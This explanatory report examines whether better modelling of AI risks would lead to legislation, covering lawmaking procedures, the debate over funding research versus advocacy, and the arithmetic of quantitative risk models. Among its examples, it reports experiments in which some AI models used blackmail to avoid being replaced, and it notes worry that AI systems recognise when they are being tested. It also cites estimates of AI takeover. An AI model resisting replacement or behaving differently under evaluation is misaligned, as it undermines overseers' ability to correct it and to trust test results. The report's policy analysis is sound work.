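# Whether better modelling of AI risks would lead to legislation, and how legislatures respond to expert analysis

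## The question and the terms it needs

Legislatures in the United States and Europe now write laws specifically about artificial intelligence. Most deal with particular uses, such as faked images or automated decisions about jobs and loans. Fewer deal with the risk that a very capable AI system could contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. In the US, the states have moved first while Congress has done little, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

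People who work on AI policy disagree about what holds back laws on mass harm. Some think legislators lack rigorous estimates of the risk, while others agree with the title of a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Suppose a legislator must vote on a bill about advanced AI and has heard estimates of the danger that range from negligible to extreme. Researchers then replace those with a single, much better estimate, such as a well-supported figure for the chance that a given AI model causes a thousand deaths within five years. The question is whether legislatures would then pass more laws, and whether those laws would be better.

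An estimate of that sort comes from a risk model, which is an explicit account of how an AI system could cause harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each route is. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it supplies one input to a risk model. It might show that a model can guide a novice through part of a laboratory procedure, but whoever builds the risk model still has to estimate how many attacks and casualties could follow. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them, and a law's compute threshold is the amount above which its duties apply. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, so a state law can lose its force after it passes, even if it is working.

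### Where a bill can stop

This report uses California as its example of a US state because it has one of the first laws on frontier models. A member of the state Assembly or Senate introduces the bill, and each member may introduce only 35 in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. One or more policy committees examine it. An appropriations committee then estimates its cost, and if the cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, less for some bills in the Senate), the bill generally goes onto a list called the suspense file. Twice a year, the appropriations committees review hundreds of bills on these lists and announce which will go forward, and the rest cannot advance that year.

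Committee chairs typically give no public reason for these choices, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, so an outsider cannot tell whether a better study would have saved a bill that died in committee.

A bill that survives needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of the 40 in the Senate, and then goes through the same steps in the other house. The governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but almost never does. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed 123 of 917 bills, or 13.4%, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025). The governor also has little time to review bills. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of the 2026 session, which gave the governor 30 days to decide, according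 to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

A bill can fail at more points in the US Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes them. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, majority-party leaders then choose which of the surviving bills reach the floor. In the Senate, a simple majority generally cannot end debate, so a contested bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president may veto, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Much of Congress's policy expertise is in its committees, so analysis tends to come in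 early, well before a bill comes up for scheduling by House leaders or needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Few measures introduced in Congress are completed. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 measures, including resolutions, introduced in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and 275 completed, about 1.4%. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked the bills that the House passed between 2017 and 2023. In each Congress, 56% to 61% of them received no Senate action, not even a hearing, and only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor. Most of the failures therefore happened without any senator having to weigh evidence for or against the bill in public. Of all the House-passed bills, 28% became laws in their own right, and between 7% and 12% were included in larger laws, so counting bill numbers understates how many ideas become law.

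In the European Union, a law normally begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the text. A committee leads the work in Parliament. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*. A proposal can have up to three readings. At the first, Parliament votes by simple majority and neither institution faces a deadline, so a proposal can remain at this stage indefinitely. At the second, each institution has three months, extendable by one, and Parliament needs an absolute majority, 361 of its 720 members, to amend or reject the Council's position. The third, conciliation, has become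 rare. Negotiators for the three institutions usually settle the text in private meetings known as trilogues. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, they reached agreement on every file before a full second reading, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*.

### What counts as a bottleneck

For someone deciding where to put effort, a bottleneck is best defined as the stage of a process where an improvement would raise the final output most. Finding it means asking how much the output would change if one stage improved and the others stayed the same. The word can also mean the stage where most bills fail, which is roughly how a University of Washington comparison of two Congresses uses it. Of the bills that passed the House and Senate floors, 22.6% became law in the Congress of 1991 and 1992, against 14.5% two decades later, and the comparison places an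 important bottleneck late in the process. That definition is less useful for deciding where to put effort, because nobody may be able to do much about the stage where most bills fail.

In an invented example of the test, a bill on frontier models must clear four stages: legislators pay attention to the problem (probability 0.3), they accept a common analysis of it (0.8), they form a coalition large enough to pass the bill (0.2), and the governor signs it (0.5). Each figure is the chance of clearing that stage after clearing the earlier ones. The chance that the bill becomes law is the product, 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024, or about one in forty.

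| Stage | Starting probability | Chance of a law if this stage gains 0.1 | Chance of a law if this stage becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| Agreed analysis | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Coalition | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.120 |
| Signature | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.048 |

Perfect analysis raises the chance of a law from 0.024 to 0.030. Doubling the probability of success at the coalition stage, from 0.2 to 0.4, raises it to 0.048. Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, a 10% increase at any stage raises the chance of a law by 10%. But some stages have more room to improve than others. A stage that already succeeds four times in five can improve by a quarter at most, while one that succeeds one time in five could in principle improve fivefold.

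Choosing which stage to fund depends on the cost of improving each one as well as its room for improvement. If perfect analysis cost $1 million and doubling the coalition's chances cost $50 million, the analysis would add 0.006 to the chance of a law per million dollars, and coalition-building would add about 0.0005. A donor with $1 million should then pay for the analysis, even though the coalition is the weaker stage. People who argue about bottlenecks in AI policy often compare room for improvement when their decision calls for comparing improvement per dollar.

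The biggest thing missing from the example is any link between the stages. It treats analysis as a separate step between attention and coalition, but a good risk model might itself win attention, reassure a hesitant committee chair or give a governor grounds to sign. The answer depends on how large these effects are. If perfect analysis also lifted the coalition stage from 0.2 to 0.32, the chance of a law would reach 0.048, the same as if the coalition probability were doubled directly. Volden and Wiseman (2011) give a reason to expect some such link in *Breaking Gridlock*, their work on health bills in Congress, where they hypothesise that participants who build up expertise can learn to foresee political obstacles as well as technical ones. Better analysis could also hurt a bill's chances at other stages, since a low risk estimate would draw attention away from the problem and a precise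 one gives opponents something definite to attack.

Legislatures can also try more than once. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.024 probability of success, would produce at least one law about 22% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed bill can leave behind a draft, allies or determined opponents. But many of the bills that died on the Senate floor in Volden and Wiseman's figures became law in a later Congress.

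### Passage, content and effectiveness

The calculation also overcounts successes by treating every law as one. Whether a law passes, what it requires and whether it reduces the harm it targets are separate outcomes, and AI legislation already includes cases where success on one did not bring success on the others.

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it but stated reservations, and businesses called it unworkable. Legislators postponed its start in a special session in 2025. In May 2026 they passed a revised version by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, as Colorado Politics' *AI’s rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026) reports. The new text centres on disclosure and a right to ask for human review of an adverse decision,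 and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes it as narrower than the one it replaced. If success means passing a law, Colorado succeeded in 2024, but two years later the original duties had not yet bound any company.

The number of AI laws passed is a very poor measure of how much states are doing about mass harm, because bills can be weakened before they pass and many of the laws address other problems. The first draft of Texas's AI governance act, from December 2024, resembled Colorado's law. By the time the act passed in 2025, legislators had narrowed many of its mandates on private companies to cover only public bodies, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The same review counts 1,208 AI bills in the states that year and 144 laws. Of these, 27 contained no mandates, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio), and only 28 placed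 specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI. Two of those 28, in California and New York, require developers of frontier models to publish safety reports.

Totals also depend on which bills are counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covered only bills likely to affect private-sector AI, and found 210 for the same year, of which 20 succeeded. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by that date in 2025, despite the Trump administration's efforts to limit state lawmaking. So federal pressure has barely reduced the number of laws. It may have had more effect on their content, which a count doesn't measure.

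Effectiveness is the hardest outcome to observe, in large part because of how laws are drafted. New York's October 2026 law on companion chatbots bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, but it was signed without settling where ordinary friendliness in a chatbot ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

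Analysis could have little effect on whether a bill passes and still have a large effect on how much harm it prevents. If the text of the invented bill would prevent 10% of the expected harm when companies follow it, a 0.024 chance of passage gives an expected reduction of 0.24%. Doubling the chance of clearing the coalition stage raises that to 0.48%. If better analysis instead left the chance of passage unchanged but helped the drafters choose a sounder compute threshold and more informative evaluations, so that the text would prevent 30% of the harm, the expected reduction would be 0.72%. In this example, the coalition stage is still the main limit on passage, but better analysis reduces expected harm more. Whether real risk models improve a text that much is an empirical question, and bargaining can remove a well-founded provision as easily as a careless one.

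### How officials use research

Even a study that reaches the right people may not influence them in the way its authors expect. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven senses in which policymakers might be said to use research. Researchers in the field commonly use a shorter list of three, which this report follows.

In instrumental use, the kind most people picture, an official reads a finding and makes a decision because of it, as when a legislator sets a compute threshold at the level a study recommends. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how people understand a problem, and this later affects decisions that no single study produced. For example, a senator who thinks AI models need testing before release, as medicines do, may have absorbed the idea from work the senator has never read. In symbolic use,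 an official decides first and then looks for research to justify the decision. Officials can also cite ongoing research as a reason to delay action.

Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. Carrie Conaway, who has spent a career trying to connect research and policy, concludes that conceptual use is probably far more common than the instrumental use that people in education assume is normal. If that holds for AI, the toy calculation puts analysis at the wrong stage, because analysis would mainly affect the attention stage, years before anyone drafts a bill.

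It would also be hard to detect. Counting citations in bills and committee reports captures both instrumental and symbolic use, with no easy way to tell them apart, and misses most conceptual use, because people seldom cite the source of an assumption. Some of the 27 mandate-free state laws of 2025 set up or extended task forces to study AI. A legislature may use a task force to prepare for a decision or to avoid one, and the wording of the statute will usually be the same either way.

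## The argument over funding research or advocacy

Donors who want laws on mass harm from AI can fund research on the problem or advocacy to persuade officials to act on it. The fullest recent case for advocacy is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published in mid-2026. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does such advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

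### The case for advocacy

Segerie first points to existing safety measures that companies do not use. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would score 59%. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to buy the parts of a dangerous virus, but by mid-2026 the government had not made screening mandatory. Segerie thinks another clever proposal would add little, because companies under competitive pressure will not adopt it until a law makes them.

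The ratings only partly support Segerie. They date from 2024, and the gap between 59% and full marks is larger than the gap between 35% and 59%. Some of the missing 41 points may be for well-known measures that every company avoids, but others may be for things nobody has worked out how to do. He accepts that nobody knows how to ensure the safety of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. His claim covers current and near-future models. He argues that, for these models, compulsory incident reports and outside testing would also show whether the known measures are good enough.

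He thinks the measures go unused because few powerful people believe the danger is real. He describes four levels of engagement among policymakers. Those at level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, those at level 1 agree that AI could threaten human survival, those at level 2 push for safety, and those at level 3 keep pushing even when it means sacrifice or isolation. By his count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) by mid-2026, and about three had reached level 3. He also estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Much of the argument depends on this estimate, which he bases on his own impressions from meetings.

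The number of members of Congress who have spoken up has been doubling roughly every five and a half months. The trend cannot be extrapolated literally, since every member would then have spoken up in under two years, but it suggests that attention is already rising under the present mix of research and advocacy. Segerie doubts that attention will rise quickly enough without more outreach.

Another of Segerie's numbers needed correcting. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in one. A commenter used an AI model to read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or a similar concern. Segerie then checked again and found about nine that discussed extinction or humanity permanently losing power.

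To show what political will could achieve, he cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues much as now, and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which means the agreement would reduce the risk by 58% rather than 84%. These figures are one person's judgements. Part of the agreement's benefit would also come from giving technical researchers more time, so its value depends on research as well as politics.

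Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, made a similar case in a series of essays in 2025. At least five congressional offices he met with in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. A better estimate of catastrophic risk would not have helped these people much, because they lacked facts that a short conversation could supply.

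### How many researchers and advocates there are

Segerie uses Green-Lowe's estimate that US work on AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who opposed any regulation of AI.

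The ratio remains high under other reasonable assumptions. Green-Lowe excluded his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs because most of the field's large donors had declined to fund the group. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology, and counting them as researchers raises it to 4.0. If every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, the ratio is about 2.8. But he shares his list of names only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check how he sorted people. The count also predates the super PACs, political committees with no limit on their election spending, that were campaigning on AI by 2026.

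Even with an accurate ratio, a donor would not know where the next dollar should go. Green-Lowe argues that the value of the whole effort is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each grows in proportion to staff, an equal split is best, and moving about 73 of the 258 people he counts from research to advocacy would raise the product by 48%. Ideas also last longer than campaigns, so research from earlier years still adds to quality, which strengthens his case. But a good policy researcher may be a poor lobbyist, and if an idea is bad, its quality is negative and stronger advocacy does more damage.

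He also ranks work by its distance from a change in the rules. Legislators and regulators make the change, advocates are one step away, and people who draft bills are two. Commentary on other people's proposals is three steps away, and general theory is four. This ranking is a better guide to what gets a bill introduced than to what makes it work. For example, it places a study of where to set a compute threshold far from the law, even though the threshold determines which companies the law covers.

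### The case for research

The strongest argument on the other side concerns measurement. It comes from *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay by a researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for testing AI, so this author too recommends the kind of work their employer does. The essay's premise is that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack ways to measure the behaviour they want to regulate, tests cheap enough to run routinely, and well-specified policy options. EU and Californian rules already expect developers to evaluate frontier models, but without standard tests each company largely decides how to measure its own models, and nobody can compare the results. A single set of evaluations can take specialists months of work.

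The essay's precedents come mostly from environmental policy and food safety. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging from satellites could trace a leak to a particular site, and the EU then set import standards that use satellite checks. Regulators could enforce fuel-economy standards for cars because the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers, let them run every car through the same test. These cases are better evidence that measurement helps laws work than that it helps them pass. Congress passed the US fuel-economy law in 1975, after an oil embargo had made fuel a political emergency.

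Technology can also reduce the political will a policy needs. Wind and solar power became cheap enough that companies began to cut emissions for commercial reasons, and a commenter on the Transluce essay hopes that companies will adopt some AI safety measures for similar reasons. In the invented example of the four-stage bill, research that makes safety measures cheaper would raise the chance of forming a coalition, because companies have less reason to fight a requirement that costs them little.

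Other people blame poor communication between legislators and technical researchers. Legislators have no established way to tell researchers which unsolved technical problem is preventing a law, so researchers choose their problems for other reasons. Policymakers can also ask for things that may not work. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarking, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated content. Policymakers promoted it while its reliability was still uncertain.

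People who make this argument point to nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958 but could not reliably detect underground explosions. In 1960 the US government expanded a research programme called Vela Uniform to solve that problem, and the resulting advances in seismology helped make the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty verifiable. The US Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in 1999.

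Segerie replies that officials who want research can ask for it. The EU's AI Office asked outside organisations for the evaluations it needed to enforce the AI Act, and several formed consortia to provide them. Defenders of the argument answer that one-off requests come late, and that a permanent channel could have the research ready before legislators need it. They concede that such a channel might also answer questions no legislator asks.

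Some employees of AI companies also want tools that would let governments deliberately control the pace at which AI automates AI research. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, more than 1,300 employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Both sides can cite the letter, since its signers used advocacy to ask for research.

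Segerie's position is narrower than his title suggests, because he would fund several kinds of research. He most values demonstrations of risk. In all his presentations to policymakers he uses Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which some AI models in simulated companies used blackmail to avoid being replaced. He also wants shared safety software, measures of political support, studies that might prove him wrong about advocacy, and research into what persuades people. One of his commenters, a professional advocate, gives an example of research on persuasion. In a Social Change Lab trial of about 3,500 people, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

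Only one item on Segerie's list concerns risk models, and regulators would use those models to apply EU rules after the law had passed. He does not expect risk estimates to persuade legislators, and remarks that people seem not to care about forecasts, even from forecasters with good records. He also expects AI to do a growing share of the research while people remain slow to reach agreement, which would make advocacy increasingly scarce relative to research.

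### How advocacy could backfire

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, worries that ambitious laws passed now would lock in the wrong rules. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that early choices in regulation tend to constrain later ones. Freely downloadable models, for example, might prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, or they might be a terrible idea, and a law restricting them now would settle the matter before anyone knew. Similarly, if developers create AI that learns on the job by giving models a much larger working memory, the rules would need little change. If models instead alter their own internal settings as they work, a test before release would reveal much less about what the model later becomes.

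Segerie answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law. He says they disagree because Ball's estimate of the risk is much lower. If that is why they disagree, a risk model that both trusted could change at least one of their positions, which lends considerable support to the case for funding research.

Green-Lowe's answer also depends on a probability. He says that an outdated law would still protect people in the meantime, and that his group's model bill created an office to update its thresholds. He puts the cost to industry at about $1 billion a year and compares this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $1 billion, no more than the cost. He can reasonably say that the true probability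 is higher than that, but this calculation doesn't show that it is.

Ball has also changed his mind once. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, but supported its milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. In the interview he gives several reasons, including talks with the first bill's supporters and the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model whose reasoning convinced him that progress would be fast. New evidence therefore helped persuade a sceptic, but it came from a product launch rather than a risk model.

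Ball's best example of justified early action is more encouraging for risk modellers. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so the US government set standards for replacements before anyone had built such a computer. Ball generally distrusts acting early but accepted it here because the threat was so well defined, though few threats from AI are as easy to define.

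Legislators may also pass a law that advocates want, but for different reasons. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a 2023 post whose author has since revised some of these views, describes how this could backfire. Suppose legislators hear only about biological weapons and require companies to stop their models from helping to make them. The companies comply and go on building more capable systems. When advocates return to explain that they were worried about loss of control all along, legislators may feel misled, and companies can say they have already met the public's concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, that everyday worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets catastrophic risk onto the agenda. The disagreement depends on whether a first law makes a second one easier or harder to pass.

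*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by Leicht, argues that mass campaigns also risk becoming outdated, because popular movements hold on to simple demands while the useful demands on AI change with the technology. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would have been unworkable two years later. Leicht also thinks that public support impresses politicians only while it looks spontaneous. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he gives much of the credit to grassroots opposition that the ban's supporters could not dismiss. He expects them to dismiss the next wave of phone calls if they can trace it to safety donors. He would rather fund narrow groups with causes of their own, and he doubts that public support is the bottleneck.

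This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Segerie, because he is asking for private conversations with perhaps a thousand officials and advisers. The objection that experts lose access when they become advocates is harder for him to answer. He admits to feeling this concern himself, since governments invite CeSIA to technical meetings partly because it looks like a serious institution. He describes how about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, but it had also removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now calls an error.

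His solution is for some organisations to speak bluntly while others keep their access to policymakers. Leicht points out that moderates benefit from radicals only when outsiders can tell them apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

### What each side predicts

Segerie and Green-Lowe write mostly about whether laws pass, while the Transluce essay is mostly about whether laws can work, so both sides could be right about the outcome they care about. But their predictions should still differ on some matters.

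| Where to look | If political will is the bottleneck | If research is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with legislators | Repeated conversations change behaviour even when they contain nothing new | Meetings do much more when the expert brings a new measurement or a workable test |
| Bills that fail | Sponsors fix a technical objection and opponents find another | Wavering legislators name a technical doubt and change position once someone resolves it |
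| The months after an alarming event | Laws follow where advocates had prepared officials, even if the tools are crude | Legislators want to act but stall, or pass vague duties, because nobody can tell them what to require |
| Enforcement | Regulators with clear evidence of a violation hold back | Regulators want to act but lack tests that would stand up to challenge |

The third row is the hardest to judge because an event such as the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, changes both what officials know and how much they care.

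We can also draw predictions from the warnings about backfire. If Ball is right, legislatures will leave early AI laws in place long after the technology has changed. If the worry about wrong reasons is right, opponents of new bills will cite existing laws as proof that the problem is already being dealt with. Colorado's quick retreat from its 2024 law suggests that early AI laws may be easier to undo than Ball fears, at least when businesses want them weakened.

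## What a model of AI risk estimates

Segerie and Dean Ball disagree about early AI laws partly because they disagree about the size of the danger. A risk model might narrow their disagreement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes building one by laying out the steps from an initiating event to the harm and then making an estimate for each step.

A model of AI risk usually estimates expected harm, which is the average harm over a set period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updating such estimates, defines AI risk this way. By this definition, the same AI model can become riskier when its developer gives it more computing power or releases it to more people.

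### The parts of a risk model

The modeller first picks a route to harm, such as ransomware against small companies or the release of an engineered virus, and then estimates four quantities for it:

Expected annual harm = the sum, over all routes, of N × C × F × H

N is the number of attempts each year. C is the chance that someone using the AI system is able to carry an attempt through, F is the chance that safeguards and defences then fail to stop it, and H is the average harm if it succeeds. Each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold, so F covers only attempts by capable people. The modeller calculates the expected annual harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

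For harm that a system causes unprompted, N is the number of occasions on which it could cause harm multiplied by the chance that it does so on any one of them. The first number is enormous and the second is tiny. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm that is very unlikely in any single interaction can be very likely to happen at some point in a year. If the chance is one in a billion per interaction and people have two billion interactions a year, the chance of at least one harmful event that year is about 86%. Opposing witnesses at a hearing could therefore give very different figures that are both correct, if one quotes the risk per interaction and the other the risk per year.

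The method used to model AI risk comes largely from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that this method transfers poorly to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. Since modellers leave out routes to harm that they haven't thought of or lack the resources to study, their estimates of total risk tend to be too low.

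### One route in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public example. It comes from SaferAI, whose company ratings Segerie cites, and models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through software exposed to the internet, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

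The baseline assumptions are that AI gives attackers no real help and that there are ten groups of about ten people, each group attacking 200 companies a year. An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps. The group has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its own code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on through to encrypting the data. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. The expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

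As a check, they calculated that each criminal group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The ranges below come from an AI model prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

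| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 3.7 to 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total annual harm, including ransoms | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 199 |

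In Murray and colleagues' simulation, the most common total with AI was about $103 million, almost the same as without it, though they calculated the two figures differently. Much of the added risk comes from less likely but far more expensive outcomes. Human experts who studied the same route expected AI to add considerably more harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

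Their calculation leaves out the chance that an AI company's own safeguards stop the attacker, on the grounds that determined people can usually get round them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes that chance by multiplying the added harm by a number for how easily attackers can get at the model. The paper applies this method to Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That implies roughly $67 billion a year of added harm if anyone could use the model.

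This figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the team's own judgements. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the added harm would be about $13 billion, so the team's conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm is more reliable than the exact figure.

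Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support a number. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives one anyway, based on past cases and expert judgement. The estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a study of how attacks work in practice also finds a significant effect. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about two million deaths per epidemic, so most of the estimate comes from a rare event that nobody has observed.

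### Why the estimates are wide

Small uncertainties in several estimates can produce a large uncertainty in their product. Suppose a modeller estimates four quantities, and each true value very probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times it. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of 3, their product would be too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. An error that large is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low.

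Modellers usually assume that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. To combine independent errors of this kind, they square the spread of each logarithm, add the squares and take the square root. Four equal spreads therefore combine to √4, or twice, the spread of one. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so if four inputs are each known to within a factor of 3, their product is known only to within a factor of 3², or 9. A best estimate of $100 million then has a range of about $11 million to $900 million.

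The same rule closely reproduces SaferAI's result. The four factors in the table have ranges of 16, 8, 34 and 7, which combine to about 200.

Learning one of the four equally uncertain factors exactly would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the total only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7. Studying the least certain factor would help more. In SaferAI's model, that factor is the chance of success, and knowing it exactly would reduce the 200-fold range to about 50-fold.

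These calculations assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say modellers can rarely justify. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so a modeller who underestimates one ability will probably underestimate the other. If the four errors were perfectly correlated, the factor of 9 would become 81. Modellers can estimate the correlations between factors, but five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45.

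A wide range also pulls the average well above the typical value. If SaferAI's range were exactly log-normal, half of the plausible values would be below about $124 million, but the average would be about $450 million. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* calls averages misleading for this reason. They are still the right figure for comparing expected costs and benefits, as long as legislators also see the range.

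### The inputs and their weaknesses

Evaluations are the most repeatable input, but they measure only capability, and modellers have to use them as rough proxies for the other factors. SaferAI had to link every factor to one of two hacking tests. It used cryptography puzzles to estimate the outcome of ransom negotiations, while admitting that neither test was a good fit. Tests also go out of date quickly. The best model in SaferAI's study had solved 55% of the tasks on one of the two, Cybench. By July 2026 models were solving about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because it was too easy to show differences between new models. Participants in the 2026 workshop also worried that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them.

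Incident data is the natural source for the number of attempted attacks and the damage they cause, but it is incomplete because attackers seldom publicise failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI found differing figures for the average ransom payment, including about $550,000 and $3.9 million. Records of attacks also rarely show whether AI helped, and as more criminals use it routinely, researchers will lose the ability to observe attacks made without it.

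Modellers fill the gaps by asking experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single route. For the other eight routes, SaferAI relied entirely on experts simulated by an AI model. Where it could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For two routes, the simulated estimates showed current AI reducing the harm, partly because of an assumption that it would mislead skilled attackers and partly because the ranges were too narrow. Using an AI model to judge how dangerous AI models are is somewhat circular, a concern that Jackson and colleagues also raise.

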